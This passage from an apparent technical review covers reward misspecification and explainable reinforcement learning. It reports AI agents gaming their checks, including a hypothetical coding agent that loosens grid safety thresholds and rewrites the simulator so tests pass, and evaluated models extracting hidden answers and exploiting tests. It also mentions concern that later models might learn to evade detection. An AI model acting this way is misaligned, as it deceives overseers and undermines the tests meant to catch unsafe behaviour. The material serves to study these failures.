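All these methods give up some performance for safety. Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent away from radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman agent achieves. Readers discussing their argument on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much that matters. One held that anyone who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that rewards can be extrapolated further, because a person can sensibly reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if no person would have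 taken some of the steps towards it.

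## Whether more capable agents make a fixed reward more dangerous

How much performance to give up for safety depends on what more capable agents would do without safeguards. A more capable agent may find exploits in a proxy reward that a weaker one might miss, or it may just do the intended task better. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent does badly with almost any fixed reward. Experiments on trained systems give more mixed results.

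### A reward chosen before the agent learns its environment

In this model, the environment determines how likely a policy is to lead to each outcome. An outcome could be everything that happens to a company's software over a year. The true reward gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer writes or trains a proxy reward without knowing the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

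Both rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it. Marklund and colleagues call such rewards consequentialist. These rewards are appealing because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Training a model to imitate people falls outside the theory because it scores actions directly.

The model measures how much the designer has conveyed as the mutual information between the true and proxy rewards, which is the number of bits that knowing one would reveal about the other. A k-bit message can convey at most k bits about the true reward, and a person's choice between two given answers conveys at most one bit.

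In the paper's main example, an electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The proxy reward counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of cuts, and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could patch this exploit once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible exploits to list in advance.

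### Two baselines and a threshold

An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The standard example is an untrained neural network. A humanoid robot controlled by one would fall over and lie there. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest average true reward that any uninformed policy can get. It represents the world before anyone deploys the agent.

An uninformed reward function contains no such information either, but a fully capable agent optimises it. The robot might rearrange the world to produce whatever camera images an untrained network happens to score highly. The primordial value, Vₚ, is the best average true reward from optimising an uninformed reward. Marklund and colleagues assume Vₚ is not negative and expect it to be close to zero, far below V₀.

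They count an average true reward below a threshold, V†, as catastrophic. They place V† anywhere from Vₚ + σ/2 up to V₀, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best uninformed reward. "Catastrophic" therefore covers very different losses, including doing only slightly worse than an idle agent when V† is near the top of its range.

### How much a safe reward must convey

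The main theorem limits how little a designer can convey and still stay above the threshold:

mutual information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ Vₚ + σ/2)

The divergence, measured here in bits, compares two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities of "yes". The other factor depends on how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, we find the highest probability that any policy could achieve it in each environment, then average over the environments the designer considers possible. The largest of these averages is p.

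The theorem's two main conditions are that the true reward is independent of which outcomes the environment makes attainable, and that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. The first condition still allows most untrained policies to lead to good outcomes, so V₀ can be far above Vₚ.

Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a true reward of 1, and that the rest have a true reward of 0. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. For an average true reward of 0.5, the proxy's favourite outcome must be safe in half of the groups. Picking favourites that well takes about

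0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) = 4 bits

per group, or 4 million bits in all. Conveying them through pairwise choices would take at least 4 million choices, forty times as many as Gao and colleagues used to train their proxy reward models.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, which is a feasible amount of information. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs safe alternatives for millions or billions of situations. However, their formula counts the bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it. If one outcome in a trillion is safe, 40 bits are enough to identify one, however long its full description. Identifying a safe outcome takes a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(8 trillion) is safe.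 The size of the bound depends heavily on the share of outcomes that are safe, which the paper doesn't estimate for a real task.

### Limiting capability

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. It uses the KL penalty from RLHF, with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies as the reference. However few bits the designer may convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some penalty strength, makes the agent do better than V₀. The theorem requires finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the mixture differ in true reward.

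The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. Relaxing the penalty slightly from infinite strength makes policies with higher proxy rewards a little more likely. Because the noise is unrelated to how good a policy is, the true-reward term makes good policies more likely on average, which raises the average true reward.

Suppose one of two untrained policies would earn a true reward of 0.4 and the other 0.6, and nobody knows which is which, so V₀ is 0.5. The proxy is a tenth of the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 10, the average true reward rises to about 0.5001.

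The theorem guarantees only some improvement, possibly as small as this one, which is weaker than the "valuable outcomes" promised in the abstract. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists. A proxy that systematically favours an exploit could make the agent worse, whatever the penalty strength. In practice, the theorem supports limited optimisation but doesn't give designers the value of β that sets the limit.

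### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so the agent cannot learn about one outcome from another. Real reward models do generalise across outcomes, well or badly, so Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward, with independence only between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

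This change could make the bound very small. If "the grid runs as it did before" were one such group, an idle agent could reach it in almost every environment, so p would be close to 1 and the bound in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 4. Rewarding that group above all others would be safe but no better than having no agent. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping leaves the bound large, but their calculation assumes a deterministic environment in which either all or none of a group's outcomes are attainable. An idle agent doesn't fit this assumption, because it can reach only one version of "as before" in each environment. The difficulty may instead be describing "as before" so precisely that a capable agent can't exploit the description.

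The assumption that most outcomes are bad is more plausible for an agent that can reshape its surroundings than for one with few options. A program that answers a single known prompt can produce any answer, so p is 1 and a few bits may be enough. The bound grows when the agent faces many different situations that the designer couldn't foresee. But the designer may have conveyed more information than the feedback alone suggests. If a reward model starts from a language model trained on large amounts of human writing, whatever that writing reveals about human preferences counts towards the total information conveyed.

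The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the best policy for the proxy. It compares this agent with one that knows nothing, so it doesn't show that danger rises steadily with capability between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model doesn't explicitly optimise any reward while in use, and they leave open the question of when such a model is safe.

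### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reached a similar conclusion without probabilities. They describe the world as a list of attributes, all of which people want more of, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy reward includes only some of these attributes. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum, because any resources used on it could have gone to an attribute that the proxy includes.

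Their example is a system that recommends posts. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the agent shifts resources towards these two, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility peaks at 20. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a utility of 14.1, so limited optimisation helps people here but full optimisation leaves them worse off than at the start.

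The loss can also be unlimited. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed 10, and the proxy counts only x. If utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, moving from x = 5 and y = 5 to x = 15 and y = −5 lowers utility from −0.01 to −148, and it keeps falling as the agent keeps trading y for x. If utility is x + y, the same move leaves it unchanged, because each unit gained in x offsets a unit lost in y.

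The general theorem separates these two cases by whether, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, fully optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes utility below any chosen level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Otherwise, the agent can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without such a loss.

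Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed, and it holds whatever route the agent takes. Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns an average over possible rewards and environments, and the losses it describes are limited because rewards stay between −1 and 1. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies only when the proxy omits something completely. It doesn't cover a proxy that includes everything but weights it wrongly, or the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where the error is a small reward for an intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues cover errors of any kind and estimate how much information would prevent them, which the earlier model can't do.

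Both papers recommend revising the reward as the agent acts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work if the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. The designer gives the agent a proxy for the attributes that currently matter most at the margin. Optimising this proxy guarantees improvement while the changes are small, so the designer replaces it before they become large. If the agent may waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

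### Small agents with the same reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this directly by keeping each proxy reward fixed while varying the agent's capability. They used nine proxies in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Their main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

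For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, for instance, small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, but networks above a certain size stopped it on the ramp, the same exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues saw. A developer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have had little warning of these sudden drops.

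Larger networks didn't cause this harm with the other four proxies. In one, the agent flew a plane and was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, and they earned points by passing checkpoints. The proxy left out the score, but survival and score rose together, so the trade-off in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model didn't arise.

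Some of the failures also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they based the true reward on the cost of treatment, including hospital visits, but it would be an improvement under a true reward that put health first.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. In the merging task with average speed as the proxy, bad policies were further from the trusted policy than acceptable ones were in only 53 per cent of comparisons, little better than chance. On another traffic task, the figure was 89 per cent. Distance from a trusted policy was therefore an unreliable warning, even when the researchers already knew which policies had failed.

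### Language models across generations

The most capable agents are now language models that write and run software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

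METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The result depends on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

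METR considers none of these figures robust. Cheating makes capability hard to measure, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. This makes it harder to plot cheating against capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on the model alone.

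Comparisons between models don't show a single trend. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models exploited programming tests less often. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 exploited the tests at a higher rate on the problems with ambiguous instructions, but there were only nine of these. *EvilGenie* couldn't rule out that exploitation had moved to harder tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5 per cent of tasks with no detected exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9 per cent.

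*SpecBench* (2026) compares scores on tests that a coding agent can see with scores on tests that it can't. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap shrank as general ability rose, though it never reached zero. Part of the gap may reflect weaker programming rather than more exploitation, because a model that can't build a sound program may still pass a few visible tests.

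*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measured how often models exploited the tests on tasks that every model in a comparison had apparently passed. Rates generally rose across releases on five benchmarks, then fell with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On SWEBench Pro, a set of software tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had exploited the test in 12 of 49 such cases and its later model Fable 5 in 36. The models didn't all have the same access to the internet or to each project's version history, so some of the differences may come from the test conditions.

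These comparisons are weaker evidence about the theorem than Pan and colleagues' experiments. Developers can change the training data, the reward and the safeguards between generations, so a newer model differs from an older one in more than capability. A falling rate of exploitation is compatible with the theorem, which assumes a fixed reward, and a rising rate may come from a change in training rather than greater capability.

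The harm was also much smaller than in the theorem's extreme case, where the outcome is almost as bad as if the agent had optimised a random reward. Most of these exploits only spoiled a test score, although in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cases do support one premise, that capable agents find high-scoring strategies their designers didn't intend, but they don't test the assumption of independent rewards or measure how many bits a safe reward would need.

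A fall in detected exploitation can also be hard to interpret. METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since those models could have learned to evade detection. Checking this would require access to a developer's internal systems that pre-release tests don't normally provide.

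## How the behaviour of a trained policy is explained

Explainable reinforcement learning aims to explain, in a form people can use, why a policy acts as it does or what it will do. Developers can't learn why a policy chose its exploits, or what it will do in untested situations, just by counting those exploits. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify the methods.

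### What there is to explain

Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of events or the whole policy. In the traffic simulation described earlier, somebody might ask why a car stopped on the ramp at a given moment, how a particular jam built up, or how the car behaves at ramps in general. They might also ask what objective the policy's behaviour works towards. Knowing the reward doesn't answer that, since the CoinRun agent had a correct reward and still learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

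A good explanation is faithful, meaning that what it claims is true of the policy, and usable, meaning that people can work with it in the time they have. If an explanation predicts actions, one can test its faithfulness by measuring how often the predictions match what the policy does. If it gives a reason for an action, the usual test is to change the supposed reason and see whether the action changes as the explanation implies. A neural network's parameters describe its policy exactly, but they aren't a usable explanation because nobody can read millions of numbers. An explanation such as "the car wants to get home quickly" is easy to use but may be false.

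Some developers train a policy in a readable form from the start, such as a set of rules. Others train a network first and explain it afterwards. This does not affect the network's performance, but the explanation is separate from the policy and may not match it.

A policy is explainable if somebody can give reasons for its behaviour, and explicable if its behaviour matches what its users expect. If a delivery robot makes a detour around a wet floor, somebody can explain the detour by pointing at the floor, but the behaviour is not explicable to a user who expected the direct route. Behaviour can also match expectations for the wrong reason, as the CoinRun agent's did during training. Designers can train a policy to be more explicable, for example with a constraint, whereas explaining a policy does not change its behaviour.

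### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the policy's input, usually an image, to mark the parts that most affect the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps are quick to compute, but they are often hard to read, and a tiny change to isolated pixels rarely corresponds to anything that could happen in the environment.

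Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small region of the image instead. If the region contains the ball in a game of Pong, the blur makes the ball's position less certain without adding a new object, as a grey square would. The program then compares the network's logits, the numbers that it converts into action probabilities, before and after the blur:

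saliency of a region = ½ × the sum over actions of (logit before − logit after)²

If blurring the ball changes the logits of two actions from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.4 and 1.8, the saliency is ½ × (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 frame. A second map uses the network's estimate of future reward in place of the logits.

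The score can be high even when the blur has no effect on the policy. If the blur raises both logits by 1, the saliency is 1, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. Saliency is similarly ambiguous for agents that choose actions by their estimated value. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each output of such an agent reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is. A region may therefore be salient because it affects the estimated value of the state, whatever the agent does next.

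Greydanus and colleagues used their saliency maps to study a Pong agent that won over 95 per cent of its games, often with a shot its opponent couldn't return. Watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed high saliency on the agent's own paddle and almost none on the ball while the agent set up the shot. They concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the game and the opponent were fully predictable.

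The saliency map does not establish that conclusion, because the agent had a memory of earlier frames and the method blurred only the current one. Low saliency on the ball could mean that the agent ignored it, or that the agent could already predict its path from earlier frames. One could distinguish these possibilities by changing the ball's course and checking whether the agent adjusts.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tests an explanation based on saliency maps in Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. Strong agents often cut a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the area around it, which could be read as evidence that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers changed the game state to move the tunnel, keeping everything else consistent with the rules. If the agent recognised tunnels in general,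 the saliency pattern should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

The original map still correctly showed how the blur changed the output. The mistake was going from pixels to a concept such as "tunnel". Researchers often take this step. In 11 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses precise enough for an experiment to refute.

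A program can check whether a saliency map is faithful at the level of pixels, without any human judgement. Huber and colleagues used two such checks to compare five perturbation methods on four Atari games. One scrambles the network's parameters and tests whether the map changes, since a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the network has learned. The other degrades the input according to the map and measures the effect on the output, which should be large when the most salient parts are degraded first.

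### Trees and programs that imitate the policy

A surrogate is a simpler policy trained to imitate the original. It is often a decision tree, which asks yes-or-no questions about the state and gives an action at the end of each path. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method for building one, called VIPER. It needs the trained network, a way to run it in its environment, and a Q-function. The Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. VIPER works as follows:

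1. Run the network and record the states it visits, with the action it takes in each.
2. Draw a training set from these records, favouring states in which a mistake would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Run the tree, and label every state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there.
5. Add these states to the records and repeat from step 2. After the last round, keep the tree that did best in testing.

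Step 4 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states the network never visits. Without examples from those states, the tree would have no guidance on how to recover.

In step 2, the weight of a state is the value of following the network from that state minus the lowest Q-value among the actions available there. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.5 and 9 and the network takes the best one, the weight is 1. If the values are 10, 8 and −40, the weight is 50, so this state is fifty times as likely as the first to enter the training set.

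Bastani and colleagues give an example of how counting all mistakes equally can mislead. An agent moves along a corridor, and the best policy goes left and then, at one particular state, down to a large reward. A surrogate that always goes left differs from the best policy at only that state on its route, but it earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere, yet it reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end. The share of matching actions is therefore a poor guide to performance. The second surrogate also shows that a policy can perform well without being faithful to the one it is meant to explain.

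On Atari Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's maximum score of 21. An earlier method that counted all mistakes equally needed 7,967 nodes. The network worked from images, but the tree worked from seven numbers that gave the position and velocity of the ball and the motion of the paddle. If the network had used anything else on the screen, the tree could not have shown it.

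A second experiment shows how a surrogate can mislead. On a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes got a perfect score in 50 test games. A mathematical check of every possible starting position then showed that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge. The network didn't fail in that case, though nobody could rule out other failures. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault that the network didn't have. This didn't matter to Bastani and colleagues, who meant the tree to replace the network. They fixed the tree by adding one node and proved that the new version never loses.

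Large trees are hard for people to use. To control a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a person can't work through the rules that led a deep tree to an action, even though a computer can always list them. Pruning the tree makes it easier to read but less faithful to the original policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that trees extracted in this way perform poorly whenever a tree is a bad approximation of that policy.

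A surrogate can also be a short program. VIPER's trees normally compare one quantity at a time with a fixed threshold, so they need many comparisons to approximate a rule such as "move left if the ball is to the left of the paddle", which a program can state in one line. However, good programs are harder to search for, and trees remain more common. In the survey by Saulières, 17 of the 34 papers on surrogates use decision trees and 5 use programs.

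### Summaries made of selected episodes

Instead of rewriting the policy, one can show people what it does. Most of an agent's time is uneventful, so somebody who watches a random stretch may learn little. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments at which the choice of action matters most. They define the importance of a state as

I(s) = the highest Q-value in s − the lowest Q-value in s

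Whether to take the only motorway exit for miles is a more important choice than which of two streets to take to the same place. In experiments with Pac-Man, the program ran 50 games and kept the five most important moments that were at least 50 steps apart. It showed each as a 40-step clip that included what led up to the choice and what followed. People who watched these clips were better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who watched random clips.

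The most important moments are often alike, so a summary might show five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This leaves room for less important moments of a different kind.

When a policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the importance score equals VIPER's weight for the same state. Both depend on Q-values that the agent learned from the proxy reward. If the cleaning robot's proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, and nothing the robot does in the kitchen affects its work elsewhere, then every action in the kitchen has the same Q-value and the importance is zero. A summary will leave out the kitchen, and VIPER will never sample those states to train its tree. An exploit that earns a lot of proxy reward is much more likely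 to appear, because the alternatives have far lower Q-values.

Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poorly trained agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. The score also uses the worst available action, which is not very informative if there are many actions and the agent would never consider the worst. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the most important states, which makes their summaries look alike. It proposes comparing agents by showing the situations in which they disagree.

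### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have to be different for the policy to act differently. A typical method starts from one state and searches for the closest state in which the policy takes another action. Suppose an insulin controller gives a dose at a glucose level of 150, and the closest state in which it gives none differs only in having a glucose level of 131. The explanation is then "it would have given no dose if glucose had been 131". Saulières cites an earlier review that found few methods of this type in reinforcement learning.

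For a decision tree, it is easy to find the smallest change to a state that leads to another action. Every path to another action is a list of thresholds, so a program can calculate the smallest change that satisfies each list and take the smallest of these. Bastani and colleagues did this to measure the robustness of their Pong tree, and it took under 3 seconds per state. With a neural network trained on the same seven numbers, a specialised program took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out on another after an hour. Most methods for networks therefore return a nearby state that isn't provably the nearest.

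A counterfactual marks a point on the boundary between two actions, but it doesn't explain why the boundary lies there. The insulin controller might stop at 131 because lower levels are dangerous or because its reward counts the cost of insulin. Several equally close counterfactuals can also suggest different reasons, for example if one changes glucose and another changes recent meals. The nearest state may also be impossible, such as a Breakout screen with half a ball. The policy still chooses an action in that state, but that action is weak evidence of how it behaves in play.

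### Splitting the reward into components

None of the methods so far shows what the policy stands to gain from its choice. Reward decomposition does. Many proxy rewards are sums, for example of speed, fuel use and a penalty for crashes, and ordinary training combines them into one number. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them apart. Their agent learns a separate Q-function for each component c and takes the action with the highest total. After each step from state s to state s′, the program moves the estimate for every component towards

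r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward just received for that component and a⁺ is the action with the highest total in s′.

The estimates for all the components have to be based on the same next action. An older method used whichever next action was best for each component, and in a small grid game its agent stopped just below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. The treasure estimate was based on taking the treasure next, and the gold estimate on fetching some gold first. Walking into the wall left both options open, so its total was higher than the total for taking the treasure, which would end the game. The researchers found the cause by looking at the components separately. They prove that, with a shared next action, the estimates converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table and tries every action often enough. The proof doesn't extend to neural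 networks, although their network version came close to the correct values in the same game.

For a worked example, take a self-driving car on a motorway ramp that can stop or merge. Its proxy reward adds up the average speed on the motorway, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for hard braking. Suppose the car has learned these Q-values:

| Component | Stop on the ramp | Merge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
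| Motorway speed | 62 | 50 | +12 |
| Collisions | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Hard braking | −7 | −2 | −5 |
| Total | 54 | 44 | +10 |

The car stops because stopping has the higher total, 54 against 44, and the last column shows how much each component contributes to the difference. With many components this column becomes long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues reduce it to a minimal sufficient explanation. This is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, together with the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. Here, the explanation is that the car stops because the gain in motorway speed, 12, outweighs the hard braking, 5. Speed did determine the choice, because without the speed row merging would have the higher total, −6 against −8.

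Suppose the true reward also counts the time that other drivers spend waiting behind the car, which contributes −90 for stopping and −10 for merging. The difference would change from +10 to −70, making merging much better. But the proxy has no component for waiting, so the car has no estimate of it and the table has no row for it. The explanation would be the same if the ramp were empty. It correctly describes how the proxy led to the action, but a reader would notice the omission only if they already knew that waiting drivers matter.

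The method requires developers to train the agent with separate reward components from the start. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) avoids this by explaining an already-trained controller. It runs the controller on recorded network conditions, adds up the discounted future reward for each component, and trains a second neural network to predict these sums from a state and an action. Some runs begin with an action the controller would not normally take, so that this second network also learns what those actions lead to.

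*CrystalBox* gives the example of a controller that sets the picture quality of a streamed video. Its reward has components for quality, changes in quality and stalling. The controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another, although the two had very similar histories. LIME, a common tool that ranks the inputs by their influence on a decision, gave nearly the same ranking for both. *CrystalBox* predicted that high quality would cause stalling in the first situation but not in the second, which accounts for the different choices.

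Patel and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing the predicted component returns with those the controller gets on held-out recordings. This tests whether the predicted consequences are accurate, but not whether the controller chose the action because of them, since the second network plays no part in the choice. In the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues, by contrast, the agent chooses its action using the same numbers that people see. Patel and colleagues' method also needs a reward at nearly every step. In a game such as chess, where the only reward comes at the end, the returns would vary too much from run to run to be easy to predict.

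*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines reward decomposition with HIGHLIGHTS. Viewers see clips of the selected moments and, for each, how the reward components compare. The clips show how the agent behaves in general, and the components explain its individual choices.

### Forecasts of future reward

A Q-value also hides when the agent expects its rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to reach a chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards at each step are:

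| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The undiscounted rewards are equal, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. The two Q-values alone would not reveal this.

To forecast future rewards, the network predicts a list of numbers for each action, with one for the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one for all reward after that. The list adds up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent can still choose actions as usual. During training, the target for the first number is the reward just received. The targets for the later numbers come from the forecast for the next state, shifted by one step and discounted. Training only the total did not work, because many different lists have the same total. For long tasks, each number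 can cover several steps, which keeps the list short but makes the timing less precise. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents this way, and the new agents scored close to the originals.

The numbers are averages, so an expected reward of 0.5 could mean a certain reward of 0.5 or an even chance of a reward of 1. If every reward is either 0 or 1, dividing the expected reward by the discount gives the probability of a reward at that step. In the drone's world, a forecast of 0.43 at step 4 would mean a probability of 0.43/0.95³, or about a 50 per cent chance of a coin. A saliency map for a single entry in the list can also show which parts of the screen affect the reward expected at that step.

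*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the forecast by component as well as by time. For the car on the ramp, it could show that the penalty for hard braking comes at once and the gain in motorway speed builds up over several minutes. It also forecasts events, such as a collision at a given step. These events don't have to be part of the reward, so forecasting them is a way around the main limitation of reward decomposition. A designer could ask for the chance that a driver is still waiting on the ramp after ten minutes, even though the proxy doesn't include waiting time. However, the designer has to think of the event first, and a designer who had thought of it might well have put it in the reward.

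### Features inside a language model

Most of these methods suit policies with a modest number of inputs and actions. A language model's state is a text of any length, and its reward in RLHF is a single score, which can't be decomposed unless developers train several reward models. Researchers therefore also look inside the network. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them.

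A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network trained separately on activations recorded from the language model. Its first half converts an activation vector x into the strengths f₁, f₂, … of a large number of features, most of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the vector by adding up a fixed direction dᵢ for each feature, multiplied by the feature's strength. Training minimises

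the squared distance between x and f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The last term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how strongly. (Practical versions add a constant vector, and some replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features.)

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (3, 4) exactly from the first two features with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ, or from the third feature alone with strength 5, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the option with the lower penalty. If many activations point in the third direction, that direction probably corresponds to something the model represents as a unit.

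The autoencoder's features have no names, so researchers read the passages in which a feature is strongest and propose a label, such as "flattery", or have another language model propose one. To test the label, they change the feature's strength, put the altered activations back into the model and let it continue writing. If raising the feature makes the answers more flattering, the feature affects the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. Developers can also compare the reference policy with the trained one to see which features have become stronger on the same prompts.

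Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays unexplained and may include something the model relies on. Changing λ or the number of features can split one feature into several or merge several into one, so there is no single correct list of features. An autoencoder fitted only to the reference policy can also miss a feature that reinforcement learning created, which is a serious gap if the goal is to find what training changed.

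### Stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people can read this reasoning as an explanation. It needs no extra tools, and it can cover a whole sequence of actions and include things that no reward component measures. For example, a coding agent might write that the tests check only three inputs and that it will return the expected outputs for those three. A reader would learn both the agent's plan and the weakness in the tests that it will exploit.

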